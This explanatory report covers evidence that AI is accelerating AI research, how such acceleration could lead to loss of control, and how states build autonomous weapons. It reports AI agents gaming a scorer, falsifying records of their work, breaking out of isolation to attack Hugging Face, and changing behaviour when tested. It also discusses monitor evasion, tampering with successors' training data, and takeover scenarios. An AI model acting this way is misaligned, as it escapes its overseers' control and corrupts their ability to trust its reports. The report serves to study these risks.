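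Timed experiments have produced far smaller estimates. In early 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to do some tasks with AI and some without. The tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. In a later study, which METR (2026) described in February, developers from the original group took 18 percent less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4 percent less. Both confidence intervals included zero. METR suspects that the true gain was larger, because the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to drop out of the experiment. These results are also too old to show how much Anthropic's staff gain from the models of October 2026. They are still a good reason to distrust self-reports, since METR found that developers could badly misjudge their own speed-up.

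Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day as in earlier years, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, modeled what the increase might mean for research as a whole. In every model he tried, coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's output, assuming that a line of code is as good and as concise as it used to be. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the result depends heavily on the assumption about quality. In Greenblatt's model, a doubling would speed up software progress about 1.5-fold.

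The productivity evidence is consistent with AI having a large effect on the pace of progress, but also with a fairly modest one. METR concludes that the interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace, not that they show it did.

### The computing power behind the experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic also uses chips to test ideas, and it may have bought far more chips for that purpose. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli gives this as the main objection to the 80 percent figure. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and each additional chip for testing becomes more valuable. A sensible company would therefore increase its research compute along with its AI labour.

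In Greenblatt's model, raising both labour and research compute 1.9-fold speeds up software progress 1.9-fold. Raising labour alone by that much would speed it up only about 1.4-fold, so labour would account for a little under half of the increase and compute for the rest. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below 50 percent after accounting for research compute, and says the conclusion does not depend on this equation.

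Two other economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, reached a similar view using a different method. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* reports that they found faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much came from AI.

The two accounts lead to different predictions, even though one could credit AI with the effect of the extra chips if AI is the reason they were worth buying. AI labour can grow as the software improves, while a company that has just multiplied its research compute may be unable to do so again next year. The larger the chips' share of the acceleration, the sooner it should fade when purchases slow down. Tadepalli also concludes from his result that rules restricting research compute would slow AI progress more effectively than METR's figure implies.

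METR looked for such limits and found no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months in algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments. It warned that it was not confident in this result and that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers cannot tell whether experiments have become less dependent on chips, which would make a runaway loop more likely, or whether Anthropic has plenty of chips on the way.

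### What the redactions leave out

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. The findings did depend on the removed information. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. The public has to rely on METR's judgement much more than METR considers ideal.

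Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster and so worsen the risks that concern METR. This is a reasonable argument against publishing a training method, but a much weaker one against publishing how fast research compute has grown. That number could settle a good part of the dispute with Tadepalli, and rivals would learn little from it about how to build a better model.

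Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and investors may like to hear that a company's research is accelerating. METR has less at stake. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models. According to Mowshowitz, METR's staff had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so they were probably not looking to confirm what they already believed.

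### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing severe risks from its models, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The forum post *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the policy as defining this as twice the rate of progress before AI assistance.

In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company considered this more likely too high than too low, but thought the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. "Less than two" is an accurate description of that figure, but "about two"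 would have been more informative for most readers.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and said that the public report had understated the overall acceleration. These judgements are compatible because the threshold concerns how fast capabilities are rising, and a model can be fairly safe while its successors are arriving too quickly.

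By early November, Anthropic's position had changed. The company said in an amended filing for its planned stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to a quotation on the policy writer Dean Ball's blog, Hyperdimensional. After reading her colleagues' report and the policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. McCandlish said on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

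Whether Anthropic has crossed the policy's threshold of two depends partly on the starting point. METR's figures imply an AI-attributable acceleration of about 1.7, but they are measured against a period that ended in October 2025, when Anthropic's staff were already getting some help from AI. The policy's baseline is the pace before any such help. If AI was already speeding up progress by an average of 15 percent during METR's baseline period, the acceleration by the policy's standard would be 1.7 times 1.15, or just under two. Tadepalli's objection points to a lower figure. The estimates are too uncertain to show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, and applying the policy could require distinguishing 1.9 from 2.1, which nobody can currently do.

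According to The Indian Express, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards the more ambitious goal of building an AI researcher by March 2028, one able to advance both deep learning and alignment. This target shows what the company expects, but little about how fast its research is moving now. OpenAI's data on tasks are more useful for judging that.

### Sixteen minutes of reliable work

In September 2026 OpenAI published monthly figures on how well its AI systems performed real research tasks inside the company. Google DeepMind released a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI followed with a longer series in November. Naam used these data to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that the systems complete 80 percent of the time. He got about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His figure for OpenAI is higher than the company's own because he allowed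 for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the tools the AI was using.

Benchmarks give much higher figures. On METR's test tasks, Mythos Preview had an 80 percent success rate on tasks of about four hours. Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extended that trend using Anthropic's capability index and estimated that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Naam calculates that benchmark estimates made this way are 33 times the real figure at OpenAI and 41 times the real figure at Google. He also found that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than these projections implied, so the gap has been widening.

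Part of the gap arises because METR's task lengths reflect how long a generally skilled programmer would need, while an expert who knows the code might finish up to ten times as fast. If the full factor of ten applied, a gap of about threefold would remain at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. Much of the rest is probably due to the messiness of real research, which often lacks the clear instructions and automatic marking that benchmark tasks need.

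The sixteen-minute result is far short of what an AI system would need to run a research programme. If the measured system made mistakes at a constant rate and nobody corrected them, it would get through an eight-hour day without failing in about one of every 800 attempts. Systems can catch some of their own errors, so the true odds are better, but anyone relying on this one would still want a person to check its work.

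This does not contradict METR's finding, because a researcher who hands over dozens of 16-minute tasks a day and quickly checks the results can get much more done. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly as an assistant, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. Naam's data also come from different companies (OpenAI and Google) than METR's (Anthropic). His figures are strong evidence that AI cannot yet do research unaided, but weak evidence about how much it speeds up the people who use it.

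According to McCandlish's summary, METR also concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training without people.

### Weak and strong recursion

Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes the blog in a personal capacity, thinks the debate has conflated two kinds of feedback. In what he calls weak recursion, a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself. For example, railways carried the rails for new railways, and smiths used iron tools to make better iron. In strong recursion, a technology would plan and carry out the development of its successor autonomously, which as far as he knows has never happened.

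He accepts METR's report as good evidence that weak recursion is happening on a large and quickly growing scale, but he sees almost no evidence of strong recursion. METR found faster improvement on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that people usually specified those tasks, in pursuit of goals that managers had set. He adds that the agents run on chips, which every leading developer has installed in enormous numbers since METR's baseline period. On this view, the acceleration still depends on how much capital the companies can raise.

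The distinction is useful for describing the present, because full automation and a better assistant call for different precautions, but it is less useful for predicting whether progress will run away. In the growth models of the previous section, the outcome depends on how much each gain in capability adds to research effort, and that contribution can be large while people still choose the projects. In the model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, which understates bottlenecks, growth can become explosive while people still do most of the tasks. The absence of strong recursion therefore does not rule out a capability explosion. Ball himself expects that weak recursion could bring faster gains over the next year or so than any seen so far.

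### What would tell the two readings apart

A pace 1.9 times the old one fits two explanations. AI may have begun to drive its own development, in which case each new model will raise the pace again. Or Anthropic may have had a large but temporary boost from better tools, more chips and the chance to catch up. An assistant that doubles everyone's speed raises the pace once. The pace then stays there, or falls as ideas get harder to find, unless the next assistant is enough of an improvement to raise it again.

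More months of OpenAI's task data would help show whether the length of task that its systems complete reliably is growing. If that length began doubling every few months, as the benchmark trend implies, Naam's case against near-term automation would be much weaker. If it stayed close to 16 minutes while index scores kept climbing, the index would be a poor guide to research ability. Neither result would show how much AI speeds up researchers who supervise it closely.

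A company could test directly whether AI speeds up its own development by giving its newest model to randomly chosen research teams while the others kept last year's. The comparison would need to run for months and count discoveries that improved a later model, since measures of code and working speed have misled people so far. It would probably underestimate the effect, because discoveries made with the new model would soon be shared with the teams using the old one.

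The growth of research compute is the most informative number that already exists. In Greenblatt's model, chips alone could explain a 1.9-fold speed-up in software progress only if research compute had risen about fourfold beyond the growth that sustained the old pace. If Anthropic's had risen that much, AI labour would not be needed to explain the acceleration, but if it had barely risen beyond that growth, most of the speed-up would have to come from AI or the company's human staff.

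Testing whether the loop sustains itself would require observing AI progress while the other inputs stopped growing. A shortage, a regulation or a deliberate pause could hold a developer's staff and chips constant for a year, while it kept using each new model to help develop the next. If the pace of improvement kept rising through several generations of models, the AI systems would be producing the growth, whereas a fall back towards the old rate would mean that the acceleration had come from the extra chips and people.

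## How a fast rise in capability could end in loss of control

AI progress could keep accelerating for several generations of models without necessarily harming anyone. The developer might test every model properly, find that each followed instructions, and use them to cure diseases. For the acceleration to end in loss of control, other things would have to go wrong too. Governments and outside experts would learn of the jump too late to step in. The developer's safety tests would miss a dangerous system, partly because other AI systems did most of the checking. That system would have aims its developers did not intend and enough access to act on them, and people would notice too late or be unable to undo the damage. Preventing almost any one of these failures might prevent the catastrophe.

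Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that the danger of losing control does not depend on an explosion in capability, because companies are already giving AI agents more of their research work and more access to their systems. A fast rise still makes each failure more likely by leaving less time to catch it.

### A jump that outsiders cannot see

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company could automate much of its research without anyone outside noticing, because developers use their newest models internally before releasing them. It also estimates how large the automated workforce could be. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. On research tasks lasting up to eight hours, AI systems have used about 500,000 tokens each. At that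 rate, OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of 20 million researchers. The figure could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes that systems as good as human experts would cost no more to run than today's. But even an AI workforce equivalent to 20,000 people could go unnoticed, because it would not need the offices and job advertisements that 20,000 human hires would require.

The researchers quoted in Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself* thought that companies' best internal models were only one release ahead of their public ones, because investors reward companies for showing what they have. Tom Davidson told the magazine that this could change once internal systems drive most of the research, since hiding them would then protect a company's lead. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for a break-in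 at the company Hugging Face in July 2026 was a prototype that its developer never intended to release. A rule requiring tests only before public release would not have covered that prototype.

Governments could close this gap by making companies report how much of their research AI does, or by placing auditors inside them. Auditors still depend on what the company lets them check and publish. Parts of METR's study of Anthropic were redacted, and Pistillo and colleagues note that METR's planned check of how much computing power the company devotes to safety was also dropped midway.

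### Safety tests that fall behind the models

Suppose the best score on a capability index rises 15 points a year. A three-month safety review will be about 4 points out of date when it ends. At double the pace, it will be 7.5 points out of date, and at ten times the pace, 37.5 points, which is more than twice the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

The tenfold pace comes from a calculation by Chan and colleagues. They used Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for three fields of AI research, which range from 1.2 to 1.9, and assumed that no other bottleneck appears. Progress would then reach ten times today's pace about a year and a half after full automation. The estimates are uncertain, and in two of the three fields the 90 percent interval extends below one.

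Tests can also fail because, as Pistillo and colleagues report, AI systems increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned (to have aims their developers would not want). Such tests therefore give little assurance that a model has not become misaligned by accident.

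A developer could remove the lag by waiting for each review before using the model. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments might require something similar by limiting how far capabilities can rise in a given period. But a developer that waits falls behind any rival that does not. Faster progress widens that gap, which makes skipping the review more tempting even as the review becomes more necessary.

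### AI systems that check their successors

The obvious way to speed up a review is to have AI do it, and companies have a strong incentive to take people out of the process. Anthropic has reported that sessions with its Claude models spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for human input, so without those waits the same work would take about a fifth of the time.

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, collected the companies' own figures on how much AI activity people still check. Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, staff read about one in every one to two million transcripts overall. At OpenAI, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of the coding agents' sessions reach a human reviewer.

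These tiny shares are not alarming in themselves. Airport staff open few suitcases, and this works as long as the scanners pick out the right ones. The more important number is how often a serious problem gets past both the monitors and the human reviewers, and no company has published it. Apollo has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting faults in real transcripts, but neither company has published a similar test of its human reviewers. The US Transportation Security Administration tests its screeners by projecting images of weapons onto their live X-ray feeds, and AI companies could test their reviewers in a similar way at little cost.

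Flaws in the systems that build and check a new model can pass down to it. A misaligned system could add bad examples to its successor's training data or alter the tests that would reveal the problem. The successor would be more capable, so it might hide the flaw better and pass it on in turn. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". Monitors with no hidden aims can also miss faults if they share the blind spots of the models they check.

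The cycle is not automatic. A system that cheats to finish its own task gains nothing by corrupting its successor unless its goals extend beyond that task. A developer could also check the new training data with an older model that the suspect system did not help build, though an older model is more likely to miss subtle tampering.

People still make the most important decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. Keeping those decisions in human hands would help if people exercised real judgement, but that is hard to guarantee because approving a recommendation takes much less effort than examining it. In one trial that Pistillo and colleagues cite, researchers secretly assigned people's AI agents an option to favour, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have chosen the same option anyway.

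### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence of AI agents acting on aims their developer did not intend comes from a test that OpenAI ran in July 2026. The test measured how well its models could solve ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems, some of which may be impossible. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, but about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained private information. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that the attack had looked like the work of one or two agents until METR investigated.

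The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could stop it from detecting their cheating. They were not looking for the test answers. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group that took part in the investigation, told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents had already found a way to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. The agents were pursuing credit for solutions rather than the solutions OpenAI wanted. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93 percent came from the hardest 22 percent, which suggests that they cheated mainly where honest work was failing.

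Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, describes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* how some agents accepted failing their own task so that the others could learn something useful. This weakens the hope that a cheating system would care only about its own task and leave its successors alone. About 7 percent of the transcripts she and her colleagues examined contained false records of what an agent had done. The agents seem to have made these as small, fairly obvious trials aimed at the scorer, but the records could also mislead a person.

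Similar incidents in 2026 involved models from Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to Pistillo and colleagues. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Most of these cases are not known to have caused real harm, and "problematic" is a broad term, so the number is better evidence that such behaviour is common than that it is dangerous.

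These incidents are strong evidence that AI agents can take unsanctioned action on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that they would try to take over. Paul Christiano, a co-inventor of a key training method behind ChatGPT, long expected AI to develop gradually and safely, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He now thinks the July attack unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would. But he also says, in the lectures published as Christiano (2026) in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over fully.

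Cotra feels that the attack, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, is more than halfway to a takeover. Scale, cooperation and concealment had certainly grown very quickly in that time. But a system that pursues only a high score has little reason to take over a company unless it works out that doing so is the surest way to control the score, and the July agents did not go that far.

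Limiting what such systems can reach would help whatever their aims are. The July models ran without the safeguards in OpenAI's public products, and one reader of Cotra's post asked why the company had not used machines with no internet connection. Chan and colleagues recommend this kind of isolation for tests. Isolating the agents that do a company's research is harder, because they need its code and computers to be useful. Pistillo and colleagues quote METR's judgment that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which copies run without the company's permission.

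### Noticing in time to reverse it

OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening. According to Forlini, the core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July, and a day later the company found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

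Detection was much faster in an incident OpenAI reported in September. A monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. Agents can do a lot in that time. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the July agents needed less than four hours to develop a way of cheating that worked across ExploitGym.

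A larger incident could overwhelm the reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues imagine one that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review 50 transcripts a week. The backlog would take almost two years to clear at that rate. Staff would work faster in an emergency, but they would have to work 100 times as fast to clear it in a week. The company could let an AI system shut down suspicious runs by itself, which would save hours but give up more human control.

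None of this shows that AI agents can resist being shut down. OpenAI could not try to stop the July attack until it knew about it, and the September shutdown worked. As long as a system runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can switch it off, restore an older model and check everything the system touched.

Chan and colleagues worry that copies of more capable systems might keep operating outside their developer's computers, in networks that people would struggle to contain. Cotra describes a scenario in which AI agents start a hidden deployment inside the company that developed them and compromise the monitoring that would detect it. Unaware of this, the company keeps supplying computing power and developing better models, and the agents recruit each new model. As staff hand over more of their work, the agents come to run the company and decide how it trains future systems.

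Cotra thinks the July agents "were really not trying very hard to be sneaky", and later ones could cover their tracks better. People would get several chances to catch a plan like this, but catching it would get harder as the agents controlled more of the monitoring. The best time to look for a hidden deployment is therefore early, while the company still has monitors and records it can trust.

### Why the window for action may close

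Chan and colleagues argue that governments should act before an intelligence explosion begins, because "the window for action may close" once it does. They point out that legal and technical safeguards can take years to set up, while an explosion could compress years of AI progress into months, so a government that waited for clear proof would start too late. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The company researchers signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

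They do not claim that an explosion will happen. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and accept that limits on computing power, diminishing returns, tasks that are hard to automate or long training runs could slow progress. Even after an explosion began, AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time. AI might also speed up safety research.

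If safety research kept pace, the lag in testing would not have to grow. At ten times today's pace, a review that took nine days instead of three months would be about 4 points out of date, the same as now. But some protective work depends on people and physical goods. In Chan and colleagues' example of a pandemic, AI could speed up the design of both a virus and a vaccine, but the virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient. Passing laws and negotiating treaties also depend on people, so they are harder to speed up than design work.

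A critic could object that the same argument would justify acting early against any danger that might arrive suddenly. Chan and colleagues partly meet this objection by asking governments to prepare measures and activate them as evidence comes in, since preparing a power to pause research is much less disruptive than using it.

### Whether capability amounts to power

Some people accept that AI may become extremely capable but doubt that this would give it much power. They see AI as a normal technology, like electricity. Electric motors worked well decades before factories reorganised around them. Even a system that planned better than any general would control nothing until somebody gave it troops, money or machines. Organisations hand these over slowly, after trials, and can take them back when something goes wrong. People might then have years to correct mistakes, however fast progress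 was inside the laboratories.

Chan and colleagues concede that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation all take time. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, has argued that the need for real-world data will also limit the speed of progress, as Transformer reported. Even a system that reasons flawlessly can fail to make progress if it starts from false assumptions about the world.

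However, a developer's own systems can do harm without first spreading through society. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, and the company can put a better model to work almost as soon as it arrives. Davidson similarly argues that companies that automate AI research produce most of the relevant data themselves. Slow adoption also offers little protection against systems that can reach people over the internet, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

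This reply is convincing about events inside the company, but a system that controlled an AI company would still be far from controlling a country. Cotra's takeover scenario ends with governments and armed forces depending fully on the compromised systems, which requires AI to spread widely, and sceptics expect that to be slow. Until then, a government that knew what had happened could cut the power to the company's data centres.

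Christiano thinks AI systems might be able to take control even if people have not come to depend on them. He expects them to have advantages over humanity in hacking, persuasion, robotics and new weapons, and argues that shutting them down would be harder than it sounds. The July attack is evidence for the advantage in hacking, at least against a company that was not expecting it. Overthrowing a government would take a long series of such successes against people who by then would be trying to stop them.

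## What autonomous weapons do, and why states build them

AI systems that escaped from their developer would still have to gain control of armed force. With autonomous weapons, governments deliberately give machines part of that control, usually one small task at a time.

### The functions of an attack

An attack involves six functions: searching an area, identifying what is there, tracking it, selecting it as a target, engaging it and assessing the result. Some of these are much more automated than others.

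Radars and video-scanning software do much of the searching, though a person still decides where to look and for how long. How well a machine identifies a target depends on the surroundings. A radar can recognise an incoming missile by its speed and course, and image-recognition software can label a tank in an open field, but people generally still judge whether a figure in a street is a soldier. Tracking is much easier to automate, and homing missiles have followed moving targets for decades.

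Selection is the decision to attack a particular object, and with most weapons a person still makes it. During the engagement, a person typically orders the shot and the munition then steers itself. People also do most of the assessment, often by watching drone video of the wreck, although an automatic gun can check whether its target is still flying.

A weapon is not autonomous if a person still selects the target, even if advanced software performs the other four functions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* says that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons, and that this can lead to dangerous oversights when armed forces deploy them.

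### A gun, a drone, a swarm and a list

The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that destroys missiles in the last mile or so before they hit a ship. In automatic mode it performs all six functions, but the crew decides when to switch it on and can stop it. Its target profile is very narrow, and few harmless objects fit it by flying straight at a warship at several hundred metres a second. According to A News, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots wants to ban weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control. Such a ban probably wouldn't cover a gun like Phalanx.

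A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that can circle while it or its operator looks for a target. In a version with automatic terminal guidance, the operator picks out a vehicle on the video feed and locks on, and software steers the drone for the last stretch. The US military calls this semi-autonomous, because a person chose the target. Other loitering munitions select the target themselves. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area and dives at radars that are transmitting. The launch crew chooses the area and time, but not the individual radar.

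Drones in a coordinated swarm share what they detect. An operator may give them a target or an area, and the software decides which drone scouts and which one strikes. The swarm is an autonomous weapon if it also chooses the targets. Whether it does can depend on a single software setting, which nobody watching from the ground could see.

A decision-support system helps people choose targets but does not fire on them. The best-known example is Lavender, which the Israeli army used in Gaza. The magazine +972 reported in April 2024 that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The army disputed the report, saying that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to verify each target independently. If the report is right, officers formally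 made every decision but had little chance to catch mistakes. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software-run "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, should count as a weapon system in its own right.

| Function | Ship's gun in automatic mode | Loitering munition with terminal guidance | Coordinated swarm | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Machine | Person, using the camera | Machine, in an area a person sets | Machine, in intelligence data |
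| Identify | Machine | Person | Machine, sometimes with a person's confirmation | Machine proposes, person checks |
| Track | Machine | Machine, after lock-on | Machine | Machine |
| Select | Machine | Person | Person or machine, depending on the settings | Person, from the machine's list |
| Engage | Machine, unless the crew stops it | Machine steers after a person commits | Machines divide the task | Person orders a strike with another weapon |
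| Assess | Machine | Person, often using a second drone | Person or machine | Person, sometimes with software |

### How the human steps drop out

Armed forces rarely set out to abolish human control. They solve a practical problem, and the solution removes something a person used to do.

Jamming is the most pressing of these problems in Ukraine. An attack drone sends video to its pilot by radio, and a jammer near the target can cut the link just before impact. Terminal guidance solves this when the jammer's range is short. If the operator locks on 500 metres from the target and the drone flies at 90 kilometres an hour, it flies without the operator for 20 seconds, and little is likely to change in that time. But if the enemy's jammers reach out to 10 kilometres, the drone flies alone for nearly seven minutes. A target tank may have driven away by then, so the drone needs software that can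 search for it or for another tank. Engineers add this software to get the drone through the jamming, but it also means that the drone selects the target.

Both armies in Ukraine also avoid jamming by flying drones that send video through a hair-thin trailing optical fibre, which radio jammers cannot affect. The fibre limits a drone's range and can snag or break, so it reduces the pressure to make drones autonomous but does not remove it.

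Fast attacks leave defenders too little time to approve each shot. A missile that appears 15 kilometres away and travels at 300 metres a second arrives in 50 seconds. An officer who needs ten seconds to check and approve each shot can deal with five such missiles at most. At 900 metres a second, the officer has time for one. The crew therefore sets the gun to fire automatically and keeps the power to stop it, so the officer who used to approve each shot now has to notice a wrong one within seconds.

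The US military expects this pressure to spread beyond ship defence. In April 2026 it revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the document describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and a human monitors. It says the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also says that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems, and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

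A military that uses large numbers of drones runs short of people to control them. A thousand drones with one pilot each need a thousand trained pilots. If a single operator supervises them all and takes ten seconds to approve each target, a thousand approvals take nearly three hours, and most small drones would run out of battery before then. The operator could instead approve targets in batches, or approve an area and let the drones attack whatever matches a target profile there. Both methods save time but leave the operator knowing less about what the drones will hit.

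### What armed forces are using and buying

The United States publishes the most about its plans. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million the year before, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The group has absorbed Replicator, a programme started under President Biden to acquire thousands of cheap drones. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports a total request of $75 billion for drones and defences against them.

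Congress is unlikely to provide anything close to that. All but $1 billion of the group's money was to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* appeared in December 2026 beside a headline that reconciliation seemed to have hit a dead end. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reported that the Senate's appropriations committee has proposed an additional $3 billion for the group through the ordinary budget. If that comes on top of the $1 billion, the group would get about 7 percent of its request, still nearly 18 times its previous budget.

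The request is also a poor measure of spending on autonomy. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* divides the $53.6 billion in reconciliation money into five parts: $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for defences against drones, $13.5 billion for supplying forces under attack, $4.5 billion for "collaborative autonomy", and $4.3 billion for staff and institutional systems. Collaborative autonomy, which covers machines working together, therefore gets about a twelfth of the total. The Pentagon also plans to acquire about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $3,000 each, and drones at that price may well depend on a pilot for every attack.

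On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, to be led by a four-star officer. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January and have the command operating by 1 October 2027. The president can create the command without new legislation, but Congress may need to act to give it the planned budget and purchasing powers, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The US Army has separately ordered faster work on autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and equipment for breaching obstacles, which it aims to field by the 2028 fiscal year.

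Ukraine has used drones on a far larger scale, but pilots fly most of them. Its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones in 2025. A pilot flies these through a camera feed, though some also have terminal guidance, which steers the drone automatically over the last stretch to its target. The documented combat swarms are small. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers had used one company's swarm software more than 100 times, usually with three drones. The soldiers chose the target, and the drones coordinated the timing of their strikes.

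Russia's Lancet loitering munition has had some form of automatic target tracking, though how well it works is unclear. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that a newer Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself, and described the computer it had found inside. This is significant evidence of what the drone was built to do, but it comes from Russia's enemy and does not prove that the drone selected its own target in any particular attack.

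China showed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines at its military parade in September 2025, but the parade revealed very little about whether people or software would choose their targets. China's published defence budget does not show how much it spends on autonomous weapons. Israel's Harpy is the clearest long-standing example of an autonomous attack weapon. The public evidence about Israel's recent use of AI in Gaza mainly concerns decision support.

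For most attacks, outsiders cannot tell how much a person was involved. A drone can leave the same wreckage whether it or an operator chose the target, and armies have little reason to publish their software settings. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, pointed to growing reports that armed forces are testing and deploying autonomous weapons. The statement describes the trend reasonably, but it does not establish whether a person or the weapon selected the target in any given strike. The Pentagon told Bloomberg, whose report NDTV carried, that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Even if this is accurate, it does not cover weapons like the Phalanx, which select targets by fixed rules instead of machine learning.

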